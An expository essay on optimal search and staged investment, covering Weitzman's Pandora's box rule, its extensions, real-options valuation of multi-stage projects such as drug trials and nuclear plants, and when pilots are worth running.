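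The right order adds little in these examples. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial on a wider family of such rules, give another example where the difference is small, but note that the loss from a plausible wrong rule, opening the box with the largest immediate expected gain, can be arbitrarily large. In their example, Pandora already has a reward of 10. One box contains 14 or 0 with equal probability, another contains 18 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and each costs 1 to open. The immediate expected gains are 1.0 and 0.6, which favours the box with 14. But the reservation prices are 12 and 13, so the box with 18 should go first. Starting with it gives an expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with the other box.

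The immediate gain would be the right measure if Pandora could open only one more box. When she can open both, a box's reservation price matters more. This is how good her current reward would have to be before the box was no longer worth opening.

### Why the other boxes do not matter

Surprisingly, Pandora can rank a box without knowing what else is available. Weitzman's proof shows that any plan that starts with a box with a lower reservation price is worse than one that starts with the box with the highest, but the algebra is long and gives little sense of why. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, found a shorter proof for the case without discounting while studying auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them.

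Suppose an investor pays the fee for opening a box and, if Pandora keeps the reward, receives any part of it above the box's reservation price. The reservation price is defined to make the average excess equal the fee, so the investor breaks even on average as long as Pandora never leaves behind a reward above that price. In finance, this arrangement is the sale of a call option with the reservation price as its strike price. Pandora now pays no fees, and the box she keeps gives her a capped reward, which is the smaller of its reward and its reservation price.

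No plan can be worth more than the average of the largest capped reward. Pandora decides whether to open a box before seeing its contents, so on average the fees she pays equal the excess in the boxes she opens. If we subtract the excess instead of the fee, a box she keeps is worth its capped reward, and a box she opens but doesn't keep is worth zero or less. Since she keeps only one box, she can't do better than always keeping the one with the largest capped reward and never rejecting an opened box that has an excess.

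Pandora's rule achieves both. When a box's reward exceeds its reservation price, she stops and keeps it, because no closed box has a higher reservation price. The box she keeps also has the largest capped reward. The boxes still closed have reservation prices below her reward and no higher than that of the box she kept, so their capped rewards can't be larger. Any box she opened earlier had a reward too small to stop her from opening the one she kept, and any box she opened later has a lower reservation price.

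In the example without interest, alpha's capped reward is 55 or 70, and omega's is 0 or 140. The larger of the two averages 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, the value Beyhaghi and Cai give for the best plan. The plan that starts with alpha falls short only when alpha yields 100 and omega then yields 240, which happens one time in ten. The department then uses omega and gives up the 30 by which alpha's reward exceeds its cap of 70, so the plan's average is 3 lower.

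The cap replaces the fee, and each cap depends only on its own box. Pandora is then choosing among rewards that are free to inspect, so the order has no further effect. The proof assumes that she must open a box before keeping its reward, and that the rewards she has found give her no information about those in unopened boxes.

### Projects with several stages

Weitzman's boxes have one stage each, so a funder who starts a project must pay its whole cost. He acknowledged leaving out the option to abandon research partway, which he thought would be very hard to model well. Kleinberg and colleagues extended their proof for one-stage boxes to show that an index remains optimal with any number of stages, provided that the searcher must complete every stage before keeping the reward.

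Scully and Terenin show how to calculate the index for a box with two stages. The first reveals a label, which gives partial information about the reward, and the second reveals the reward itself. The index is still the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying for the next stage, but the value of continuing now includes the option to stop after reading the label. The searcher therefore calculates an index for each possible label first, and then one for the unopened box.

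Suppose omega's development, which costs 20, has a first stage costing 5 and a second costing 15, again without interest. The first stage gives a good result 40 percent of the time, after which omega has an even chance of saving 240. After a bad result it has no chance. The overall probability of success is still 0.2. After a good result, the index is 240 − 15/0.5 = 210. At the start it is the z that solves

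0.4 × [0.5(240 − z) − 15] = 5,

which is 185. Dividing the work into stages has raised omega's index from 140 to 185. The best plan for the pair is now worth 87 instead of 78, because 60 percent of the time the department avoids paying 15 for a hopeless second stage.

With several projects, a department may pause one after a bad result and return to it later. If omega still had a one-in-twelve chance of success after a bad result, its index would be 240 − 15 × 12 = 60, and the department would switch to alpha, whose index is 70. It would end the search if alpha saved 100, but go back and finish omega if alpha saved only 55. An observer who saw the department switch to alpha after omega's first stage could easily mistake the pause for a cancellation.

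The index also connects this problem to the Roberts–Weitzman rule. In their model, the funder can always stop and receive nothing, and continues as long as the expected benefit μ is above the cutoff. If the funder could instead stop and receive a sure reward z, only the benefit in excess of z would matter, so the funder would continue as long as μ − z was above the cutoff. The project's index is therefore μ minus the cutoff.

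Suppose two rival projects each have an expected remaining cost of 10. The safer one has an expected benefit of 20, with a standard deviation of 10, and a cutoff of 3.0, so its index is 17.0. The riskier one has an expected benefit of 8, with a standard deviation of 20, and a cutoff of −10.4, so its index is 18.4. Although the safer project is worth more on its own (10.2, compared with 4.6), the funder should start with the riskier one and switch if its index falls below 17.0.

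Rival projects may also share their early stages. A drug company can study a disease mechanism once and then develop several compounds that act on it. Zhang (2026), in *Nested Search*, represents such research as a tree in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is a possible product. A result at a shared stage affects every product that depends on that stage. An index rule is again optimal, and the index of a shared stage depends on everything the stage makes possible. An older theorem about branching processes implied that such a rule exists, and Zhang provides an explicit way to calculate the index.

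Suppose a shared study costs 10 and has an even chance of confirming a mechanism. If the mechanism is confirmed, each compound costs a further 10 to develop and has a 40 percent chance of being worth 100. The study's index is 25 with one compound and about 44 with two, because the second compound raises the chance that at least one works from 40 to 64 percent. Adding the second compound would therefore move the study ahead of a rival project with an index of 35.

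Zhang's result requires the separate branches to be independent once the outcomes of the shared stages are known. It also requires the searcher to complete every stage on a path, which often suits product development, since a firm can't sell a drug it hasn't finished developing.

### When a box may be taken unopened

Some inspections are optional, like the research in Roberts and Weitzman's two-sided projects. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that Weitzman's rule can then fail. The paper's example is a student with offers from up to three schools. Visiting a school costs 0.25 and reveals how well it would suit the student. Attending no school is worth 0.

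| School | Possible values | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (25%), 2 (50%) or 5 (25%) | 4 |
| B | 0 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 2.5 |
| C | 0 (67%), 1.5 (28%) or 10 (5%) | 5 |

Suppose the student has offers only from A and B. If the student must visit before accepting an offer, they should start with A, which has the higher reservation price. But if they can accept an offer without visiting, they should visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, they accept A unseen and save the cost of a visit. If B is worth 3, they visit A in case it is worth 5. This plan is worth 2.63, compared with 2.56 for starting with A.

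Adding C makes even the order of visits uncertain. The student visits C first and accepts it if it is worth 10. If C is worth 1.5, the student visits A next, but if C is worth 0, the student visits B next. A fixed index for each school can't produce this policy, because the ranking of A and B depends on what the student found at C.

The problem is harder because a box now has two critical values. The first is the reservation price, which is 4 for school A. If the student's fallback is worth more than 4, it is already good enough that a visit isn't worthwhile. Doval adds a backup value, which is 2 for A. If the fallback is worth less than 2, the student should accept A unseen, because a visit is unlikely to change the decision. A visit is worthwhile only when the fallback is between 2 and 4. Bad outcomes now matter too, since one reason to inspect a box is to avoid accepting a poor one.

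Weitzman's rule still applies once the searcher has found a reward at least as high as every remaining backup value, because the option to take a box unopened is then worthless. Doval also proves that the rule needs only a small change when inspection costs are equal and the boxes can be ranked so that each box's possible rewards have the same average as the next box's but are more spread out. The searcher then follows Weitzman's order and stopping rule until one box remains, and may take that one unopened.

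According to Scully and Terenin, Fu and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every large case in a practical amount of time unless P equals NP. But good approximations exist. Beyhaghi and Cai report that under the best plan there is never more than one box that the searcher might take unopened, and that a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to inspect before taking can get at least 80 percent of the best possible value. More elaborate algorithms can get as close to the optimum as the searcher wants, but they need more computation. Most of these methods still use reservation prices for part of the search.

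### When the boxes are related

If two technologies depend on the same scientific principle, a failure in one lowers the odds that the other will succeed. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things equal, the searcher should start with a box whose reward is closely correlated with the rest, because opening it also provides information about the others. But he saw no simple rule for taking this into account.

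A small example shows how badly the original rule can do. Suppose a technology costs 40 to develop and has an even chance of being worth 100 and otherwise is worth nothing. An experiment that costs 5 would reveal whether it will work but produce nothing useful. As a separate box, the experiment has a reservation price of −5, so Pandora would never run it. She would develop the technology immediately, for an expected gain of 10. Running the experiment first, and developing the technology only if it will work, would raise the expected gain to −5 + ½(100 − 40) = 25.

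If the experiment were a compulsory first stage of the technology, the two would form a single box with an index of 50, and the rule would work again. Zhang's trees extend this remedy to many products, but only if the shared stages account for all of the correlation. Beyhaghi and Cai describe work by Chawla and colleagues on arbitrary correlation, where searchers must learn the joint distribution from a limited number of samples. If the searchers want to maximise the reward minus the fees, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of what the best plan with a predetermined order would achieve. An adapted version of Weitzman's rule does guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best such plan if they instead want to minimise a price plus the search costs.

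A practical substitute is to recalculate every untested option's reservation price after each result. Scully and Terenin describe this method for Bayesian optimisation, in which a program looks for the best settings of an expensive process by testing a few and predicting the rest. The program updates the distribution of each untested option, calculates its reservation price as if it were independent, and tests the option with the highest reservation price. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, this matched or beat most competing methods on standard test problems. The method uses what past tests revealed about the other options but ignores what the next test might reveal about them, so it would still skip the experiment in the example above.

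Costs can also be related, since equipment bought to develop one technology may make the next one cheaper to develop. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when each box adds less to the total cost the more boxes the searcher has already opened, the best plan still follows a fixed order. But finding even an approximately best plan can require an impractical number of cost calculations.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

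Pandora knows the distribution of every reward, which is a strong assumption for new technologies. Records of similar projects can partly replace that knowledge. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if rewards are independent, the number of past observations needed for a nearly optimal plan grows roughly in proportion to the number of boxes and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

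*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) studies a searcher with no such records. Each box contains either nothing or a prize that is worth the same in every box, and the searcher knows only the prize's value and the cost of opening each box. The rewards may be correlated in any way. Without probabilities the searcher cannot maximise expected value, so the searcher minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what the searcher gets and what someone who knew the contents of every box would have got.

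If a single box may contain a prize of 100 and costs 20 to open, the best plan is to open it with probability 0.8. The expected regret is then 0.8 × 20 = 16 if the box is empty and 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16 if it contains the prize. Any other probability would make one of these larger.

Auster and Che show that, with several boxes, there is always a worst case with at most one prize. Extra prizes would make the search easier without helping someone who already knew where the cheapest one was. A searcher facing the worst-case probabilities should still open boxes in order of p/c, as in Weitzman's rule for equal prizes. But the stopping rule changes, because when there is at most one prize, finding a box empty makes it more likely that the prize is in one of the others. A box that isn't worth opening alone can therefore be worth opening as part of a group.

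The best plan therefore divides the boxes into blocks with similar costs and starts with the cheapest block. At each block, the searcher either stops or opens boxes until the prize turns up or the whole block is open. The searcher opens the boxes within a block in random order, because a predictable order would cause more regret if the prize were in the last box.

Under this plan, having more boxes can lead to less search. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and every fee is very close to 20. The probability that the searcher opens any box at all is about 62 percent with four boxes, 47 percent with eight, and close to zero with ten. Finding one prize among ten equally likely boxes takes 5.5 attempts on average and costs 110, which is more than the prize is worth. The searcher therefore gives up, even though the prize certainly exists in this worst case. Larger differences between the fees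 can restore the incentive to search, because the searcher then knows where to start.

The decline comes from the regret criterion as well as from the lack of probabilities. Having more boxes can't hurt a searcher who maximises expected value, because she can ignore the new ones. Someone minimising regret has to take them into account, since any of them might hold the only prize. A funder with even rough estimates of the odds therefore has little reason to adopt this plan. The other common approach to unknown probabilities, maximising the worst possible payoff, gives no useful guidance here, because every box might be empty and so the searcher would never open one.

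## Valuing a multi-stage project as an option on an option

In the models so far, a project's estimated value changes mainly because someone works on it. The value of many projects also depends on prices that move every day, such as those of copper or electricity, and investors want a higher return for bearing that sort of risk. Economists can handle both complications with the methods they use to price options on shares.

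A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on or before a given date. The holder buys if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price, and otherwise lets the option lapse.

A compound option is an option to buy another option. In 1979, Robert Geske worked out how to price one. An option on the shares of an indebted company is an example, because each share is itself an option on the company's assets. The shareholders can pay off the debt and keep the company, or walk away from it.

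A project with stages has the same structure. A company that pays for a first drug trial buys only the right to pay for a second. Carr (1988), in *Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities*, extended Geske's approach to cases in which both the price of the next step and the value of what it buys fluctuate. This suits industrial projects better, because construction costs are seldom fixed years ahead.

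### A two-period example

Suppose a finished plant would be worth 100 today, in millions of dollars, and its value either rises by half or falls by a third each period. A firm can build the plant at date 2 for 110, but only if it spends 20 at date 1 to keep its site. The interest rate is zero. At date 2 the plant will be worth 225, 100 or 44, so the firm will build only after two rises, for a gain of 115.

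To value the project, we need the probability of each rise, which we can get from the plant's present value. If investors didn't care about risk and interest were zero, a plant worth 100 today would have to be worth 100 on average next period. Since it will be worth either 150 or 66.7, the probability of a rise would be 0.4. Economists call this the risk-neutral probability.

We value the project by working backward. After a rise at date 1, the right to build is worth 0.4 × 115 = 46, so the firm pays the 20 and is 26 ahead. After a fall, the plant can't be worth more than 100 at date 2, which is less than the 110 it costs to build, so the firm keeps its 20 and gives up the site. The project is therefore worth 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 today. Committing now to both outlays would be worth 100 − 20 − 110 = −30.

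Most of that gap comes from the right to refuse to build at date 2. If the firm had to pay the 20 but could still refuse to build, the project would be worth 0.16 × 115 − 20 = −1.6. The right to skip the 20 after a fall adds the other 12.

Using 0.4 is justified even if everyone thinks a rise is more likely than that, because an investor could copy the project. Suppose shares in an identical plant trade on a market. An investor buys 31.2 worth of them, using 10.4 of savings and 20.8 of borrowed money. After a rise, the shares are worth 46.8, which leaves 26 once the investor repays the loan. After a fall, they are worth 20.8, which repays the loan and leaves nothing. The project gives the same results in both cases, so it must also be worth 10.4, whatever the true odds.

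A decision tree, which uses the true odds and a discount rate, can easily go wrong here. If the true chance of a rise is 0.6, the plant returns 16.7 percent per period on average. Discounting the tree at that rate values the project at 20.1, nearly twice the correct 10.4. The rate is too low because the right to build is much riskier than the plant. The correct rate is 50 percent per period, at which the tree also gives 10.4. The main practical advantage of option pricing is that it doesn't require guessing this rate.

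### Two kinds of cost uncertainty

In Pindyck's two small cases, a firm should start work to resolve technical uncertainty but wait for market uncertainty to resolve itself. In the full model, which measures how strong each effect is, the firm knows what the finished project will be worth, V, and can spend only a limited amount each year. It should invest as long as the expected remaining cost is below a critical cost.

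With technical uncertainty alone and no interest, the critical cost is

(1 + ½β²)V,

where β measures how large the surprises are. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, β² is 0.4, and the firm should start even if it expects to spend 20 percent more than the project will be worth. If the standard deviation equals the expected cost, the margin is 50 percent.

Uncertainty about input costs (wages, materials and regulation) has a stronger, opposite effect. Pindyck computed the critical cost for a project worth 10 when finished, with spending capped at 2 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent.

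| Source of uncertainty | Critical cost |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Technical only (standard deviation equal to expected cost) | 13.8 |
| Input costs only (20 percent a year) | 4.9 |
| Both | 7.6 |

Technical uncertainty and input-cost uncertainty both make the opportunity more valuable, because the firm can abandon the project if costs turn out high and profit if they turn out low. At an expected cost of 8.9, a project with no uncertainty would be worth nothing, but technical uncertainty alone raises its value to 1.6 and input-cost uncertainty alone raises it to 2.2. The firm realizes the first value by starting work and the second by waiting.

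Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected to spend $1,435 on average to build it. With no uncertainty the critical cost was $1,550, and technical uncertainty raised it to between $1,609 and $1,881, so the average plant looked worth building. Adding input-cost uncertainty, most of which came from changing regulations, lowered the critical cost to between $871 and $1,293, and the average plant no longer looked worth building.

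At the low end of that range, a utility that could stop and resume construction without cost would have been right to halt an average plant that was almost 40 percent complete. That is consistent with some cancellations of the time, such as Marble Hill in Indiana, which was 35 percent complete. But the Zimmer plant was canceled when it was more than 90 percent complete. An average plant with a tenth of its cost remaining would have been well worth finishing, so the Zimmer cancellation needs some other explanation, such as a far higher estimate of the remaining cost.

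### Time to build

A large project takes years to build, and its market value can change a good deal in that time. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, treat each dollar of construction spending as buying an option to spend the next. In their model, construction reveals no information, and the value of a finished factory fluctuates at the same rate whether or not the firm is building. The firm can also pause and resume construction for free.

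In the main example, a factory costs $6 million and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year. The interest rate is 2 percent, the value of a finished factory has a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and the firm forgoes earnings worth 6 percent of that value for each year of delay. The present value of the outlays is $5.65 million, but the firm should wait until a finished factory would be worth $11.02 million.

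Part of this gap comes from construction time rather than option value. A factory that takes six years to build earns nothing in the meantime, and allowing for the lost earnings raises the break-even value from 5.65 to about 8.1. The remaining 2.9 is the extra value the firm should require before giving up the chance to wait for more information.

The cutoff falls as the work proceeds, to $7.03 million with $4 million left to spend and $1.82 million with $1 million left. A half-built factory is therefore worth continuing at values too low to have justified starting it. Faster construction also adds value. If a finished factory is worth $10 million, a building method that lets the firm spend $1 million a year is worth about $1 million more to it than one that lets it spend $500,000 a year.

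The firm in Majd and Pindyck's model should often delay a project that passes the all-or-nothing test. Roberts and Weitzman's funder learns from the work itself, so it should often begin a project that fails the test.

### Stages that can fail outright

A research project can also fail completely, whatever the market does. Eduardo Schwartz and Mark Moon added this possibility to the time-to-build model in 2000, using a drug with four phases, but they had to solve it numerically. Adkins and Paxson (2013), in *An Analytical Model for Sequential Investment Opportunities*, found explicit formulas for any number of stages by giving each stage a constant failure rate. Failure destroys the whole project, and in the equations the failure rate is added to the discount rate.

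For a single stage with a fixed cost, the firm should invest once the project's value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost. If the interest rate r equals the rate of earnings lost by waiting, b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) = r + λ,

where σ is the volatility of the project's value and λ is the yearly failure rate. With σ at 20 percent and r at 4 percent, b is 2 when λ is zero, so the value must be twice the cost. A failure rate of 8 percent a year reduces the multiple to 1.5, and 20 percent reduces it to 1.33.

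In these equations, a firm should demand less of a project that is more likely to fail, because failure can occur while the firm is holding its option, which makes waiting dangerous. Adkins and Paxson (2012), in *Evaluating Real Sequential R&D Investment Opportunities*, had already remarked that such results are not always intuitive. The equations describe a firm whose idea may become obsolete, but they are a poor description of a drug that fails because a trial shows it doesn't work, since a drug can't fail a trial while the firm is waiting to run it.

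The formulas also require the failure rate to fall as the project nears completion. Suppose an earlier stage costs 5 and the final stage costs 100. The opportunity has a 20 percent yearly chance of failing until the firm pays for the earlier stage, and an 8 percent yearly chance from then until it pays for the final one. The firm should pay the 5 when the project's value reaches about 110, and the 100 when it reaches 150. If the failure rate were the same throughout, the firm would gain nothing by paying for the earlier stage first, and should wait until it was ready to pay for both together.

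### A drug programme, phase by phase

Drug trials are the best-documented staged projects. A Phase I trial mainly tests safety, in about 50 participants on average. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and Phase III tests the drug in larger trials before the company applies for approval.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost and length of each phase. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme is one drug for one disease. The table combines these figures for a drug assumed to be worth $1 billion on the day of approval, if it is approved. It uses Sertkaya and colleagues' discount rate of 11 percent after inflation and counts each phase's cost at its start.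 Costs and values are in millions of dollars, and the costs exclude any harm to volunteers.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Months to next stage | Value of going on | Lowest value at approval that justifies the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 7.1 | 47.3% | 16.6 | 7.8 | 754 |
| Phase II | 21.0 | 28.0% | 27.2 | 36.4 | 530 |
| Phase III | 89.3 | 55.0% | 25.9 | 259.7 | 258 |
| Regulatory review | 2.6 | 91.8% | 16.2 | 794.8 | 3 |

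Each value is calculated from the one below it. At the start of Phase III, for example, the company has a 55 percent chance of reaching a review worth 794.8. Discounting over 25.9 months and subtracting the 89.3 cost leaves a value of 259.7.

The programme is worth $7.8 million at the start, although it has only a 6.7 percent chance of approval. A company that had to pay for every phase regardless of the results would expect to lose $56 million. Phase III accounts for about three-quarters of the total cost, and only 13 percent of programmes reach it.

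The programme's value depends heavily on the inputs. With the success rates that Sertkaya and colleagues used (60.2, 35.9, 65.5 and 88.3 percent), the same programme is worth $27.8 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* uses a discount rate of 8.1 percent, which would raise the value from $7.8 million to $13.3 million.

Success rates are also hard to interpret. The chance that a drug entering Phase I would reach the market was 10.4 percent in the 2014 edition of Chancellor's series, compared with 6.7 percent now. Much of the fall came in Phase I, where the success rate dropped from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to under 40 percent in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this drop to companies now looking for early signs of benefit in Phase I and dropping weak drugs sooner. If so, the lower rate partly reflects better staging. But success rates also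 fell in Phases II and III, where early stopping alone should have raised them.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates of clinical trial success rates came from fairly small samples curated by the industry, which created a risk of selection bias. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also see biases in the phase-to-phase method, and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved.

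The decline may have stopped. The IQVIA Institute reported a higher Phase III success rate in 2024, and Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says industry-wide rates held steady in 2025. Roland also reports that at small companies, programmes that used AI, mostly to design molecules, passed Phase I 75 percent of the time and did about as well as others in Phase II. The sample was small and had too few Phase III results to analyse. If the programme in the table had a 75 percent chance of passing Phase I and nothing else changed, it would be worth $16.5 million.

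### What the option method adds to a decision tree

The table is an ordinary decision tree, which is enough to account for the risk that the drug fails in trials. Whether a molecule works has little to do with the stock market, so an investor with many drugs can diversify that risk away, and the actual probabilities of success are the right ones to use. Option pricing matters for the other risk, that the drug's market value will change during the seven years of development.

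Suppose that by the end of Phase II the company will learn whether the approved drug would be worth $1.8 billion or $200 million, with equal probability. In the bad case it should stop even if the trial succeeded, because $200 million is below the $258 million needed to justify Phase III. This extra right to stop raises the programme's value only from $7.8 million to $8.7 million, but it matters more when the programme is close to breaking even. If the expected value at approval is $700 million, the plain tree gives a loss of $1.7 million, while the same proportional spread ($1.26 billion or $140 million) gives a gain of $0.2 million.

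Even that small gain may be overstated. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading reason for dropping drugs, so historical success rates already reflect some decisions to stop for commercial reasons. An analyst who uses those rates and adds an option to abandon for commercial reasons counts those decisions twice.

The Roberts–Weitzman rule gives a surprisingly similar answer to the tree at the start of the programme. The rule has no interest rate, so the figures compared here are undiscounted. Finishing the programme costs 120, and the expected benefit is 67 with a standard deviation of 250. The programme is worth 45 under the rule and 38 under the tree. To justify funding Phase I, an approved drug would have to be worth at least $492 million under the rule and $434 million under the tree.

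By Phase III, the rule and the tree no longer agree. A company following the rule would go on if the drug were worth at least $120 million, but the tree puts the threshold at $180 million. If the drug were worth $150 million, the company would lose an expected $15 million by following the rule. Roberts and Weitzman's σ can only shrink as work proceeds, but here it rises from 250 to 348 after a successful Phase I and to 500 after a successful Phase II, because a drug that may well succeed has a less certain payoff than one that will almost surely fail. The rule also assumes a steady flow of news during the trial and a bell-shaped distribution of benefits, whereas the tree has one large trial with a yes-or-no result.

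### Can anyone trust the numbers?

The copying argument behind the risk-neutral probability may not apply to a half-finished factory or an untested molecule, because nobody trades shares in them. Majd and Pindyck reply that the project itself need not trade, as long as investors can already buy assets with the same risks. A manager can then estimate what the finished project would sell for. Majd and Pindyck accept that such assets won't always exist. When they don't, Pindyck falls back on solving the problem with a chosen discount rate, but no theory then determines the right one.

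How much this matters depends on whether the firm wants to price the project or decide whether to continue it. In the two-period example, risk-neutral probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 give project values from 4.4 to 18.8, a range too wide to help someone trying to sell the project. But at every probability in that range, the firm should pay the 20 after a rise and refuse after a fall.

Volatility is a more serious difficulty. If the plant's value rose by a quarter or fell by a fifth each period, rather than rising by half or falling by a third, the project would be worth 0.2 instead of 10.4. In Majd and Pindyck's factory example, doubling the volatility from 20 to 40 percent raises the cutoff from $11.02 million to $24.53 million. They concede that the volatility, the cost of delay and even the present value of a finished project may be "difficult or impossible" to estimate accurately. The cost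 of delay is even harder to estimate when there are competitors, because it then depends on what they do.

When volatility is hard to estimate, the best approach is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Pindyck had only six years of data on nuclear construction costs, which were consistent with a yearly volatility anywhere from 7 to 20 percent. The critical cost varied a great deal across that range, but the average plant's expected cost was always above it.

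In *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, Nuijten and van Gelder (2026) defend the method for drugs for rare diseases, where uncertainty is greatest. They argue that a conventional forecast of discounted cash flows hides the uncertainty of each phase. That is a good argument against a single forecast, but not against a decision tree, which shows every phase and accounts for the company's ability to stop.

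Their point about who is investing is stronger. A large company can spread its risk over many drugs, but the founders of a start-up often have only one. They put the cost of capital at 9 percent for pharmaceutical companies and 12 percent for biotechnology companies. At those rates, the programme in the table would be worth $11.4 million to a pharmaceutical company and $6.2 million to a biotechnology company. One reason for a small company to sell a drug early is therefore that it may be worth more to the buyer.

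An option has its full value only if the owner uses it well. If managers in the two-period example paid the 20 even after a fall, the project would be worth −1.6. Managers may also stop too soon. Pindyck cites work by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason showing that when managers and investors have conflicting interests and learn different things about costs, they abandon too many projects.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. Option theory explained the size and timing of the investments, and the data were inconsistent with the simple rule of investing whenever expected benefits exceed costs. But a mine's managers can learn a good deal about when to invest from the public price of copper, and a drug company has no such price to watch. Chancellor recommends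 fixed criteria for each programme, as at AstraZeneca, and credits them for that company's run of approvals, but with only one company's record, we can't tell whether the criteria were good or the company was lucky.

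## When dividing a project into stages pays

The right to stop never makes a project worse, but arranging for it can be expensive, because someone has to run the early stage and keep the rest of the project ready while waiting for the result. Dividing a project is worthwhile when the early stage is cheap and causes little delay, and when its result predicts how the full project will turn out and could change the decision to continue. The importance of each condition is easiest to see in a pilot, a small trial run before the main spending.

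### A pilot that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 260 with probability 0.3, otherwise nothing. Its expected return is 78, so a funder who had to commit at the start would lose 22 on average and should refuse.

Now suppose a pilot is right 90 percent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. Its result will be favourable 34 percent of the time (27 percent correctly and 7 percent by mistake), and the funder builds only in those cases. The average return is 0.27 × 260 = 70.2 and the average spending is 34, so the pilot is worth up to 36.2. A perfect pilot would be worth 48.

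A pilot that is right 60 percent of the time is worth at most 0.8, because more than half of its favourable results are mistakes. A coin toss is worth nothing, because the funder would refuse the project whichever way it landed. Above about 59 percent accuracy, a pilot with accuracy q is worth 118q − 70, so each extra percentage point adds 1.18.

Accuracy therefore matters more than price here. A funder who gets the 60 percent pilot free gains 0.8, while one who pays 30 for the 90 percent pilot gains 6.2. Repeating the weak pilot doesn't help much. If the errors of five such pilots were independent, the majority result would be right 68 percent of the time and worth up to 10.5, before the cost of all five. The errors may well not be independent, because a small reactor that sheds heat more easily than a large one will do so in every run.

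Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery, where companies screen huge numbers of molecules for the few that will work in patients. In their model, increasing the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 often raised the share of correct picks more than testing ten times as many molecules. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates per success, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 needed 70, and a larger share of their picks were wrong. A second test could even make the picks worse if it correlated strongly with the first but weakly with the outcome. These simulated results apply to searches for something rare. Scannell and Bosley expect different numbers for late clinical trials, where many of the drugs work.

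A single accuracy figure also does not show whether a pilot tends to reject good projects or pass bad ones. A pilot that passes every good project but also 60 percent of the bad ones is worth only 6, and it would be worth nothing if it passed more than 69 percent of the bad ones. These figures assume that a failed project loses only the 100 spent on it. If failure also did harm, the loss from passing a bad project would be larger.

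### A result that could change the decision

The value of a pilot depends on what the funder believed beforehand. The table keeps the cost at 100 and the return at 260 but varies the chance of success and the accuracy of the pilot. Without a pilot, the project breaks even at a 38 percent chance of success.

| Chance that the project succeeds | Pilot right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
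| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 36.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 60 percent chance of success, the project is worth 56 without any pilot. An unfavourable result from the 60 percent accurate pilot would lower that chance to 50 percent, but a 50 percent chance of 260 is still worth more than 100, so the funder would build anyway. At a 90 percent chance of success, the funder would build even after an unfavourable result from the most accurate pilot in the table. Waiting for a pilot that wouldn't change the decision can also reduce the project's value. If the 60 percent accurate pilot took a year, the project with a 60 percent chance of success would be worth 50.9 instead of 56 at a 10 percent discount rate.

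### What a stage costs besides its price

A separate pilot adds to the total cost of a project, but dividing the existing work into stages may not. If the 90 percent pilot costs 20 on top of the 100, the first project in the example is worth 16.2. If the first 20 of the 100 can serve as the pilot, the project is worth 23, because a funder who goes on pays only another 80.

Each stage can also bring its own fixed costs, such as contracts, permits, a review, and keeping or replacing the team. If the team's members take other jobs while the funder studies the result, and replacing them costs 15, the average cost is 5.1, since the funder needs them only after a favourable result. Keeping them on salary would cost money whatever the result. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted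 that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributes this to overheads that continue for as long as a project does.

A pilot also delays the project. If the 90 percent pilot takes a year, discounting at 10 percent cuts its value from 36.2 to 32.9. This small loss assumes that the full 260 will still be available a year later. Scherer argues that a late project also loses the benefits it would have produced during the delay. If the 260 came from ten equal years of sales under a patent with a fixed expiry date, losing one of those years would reduce the pilot's value to 26.5, and if a rival used the year to take half the market, the value would fall to 1.

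Firms may hurry research more than is good for society, though, because a firm that finishes after its rival loses its market even though customers still get the product. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that competing firms can duplicate too much research, although some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds.

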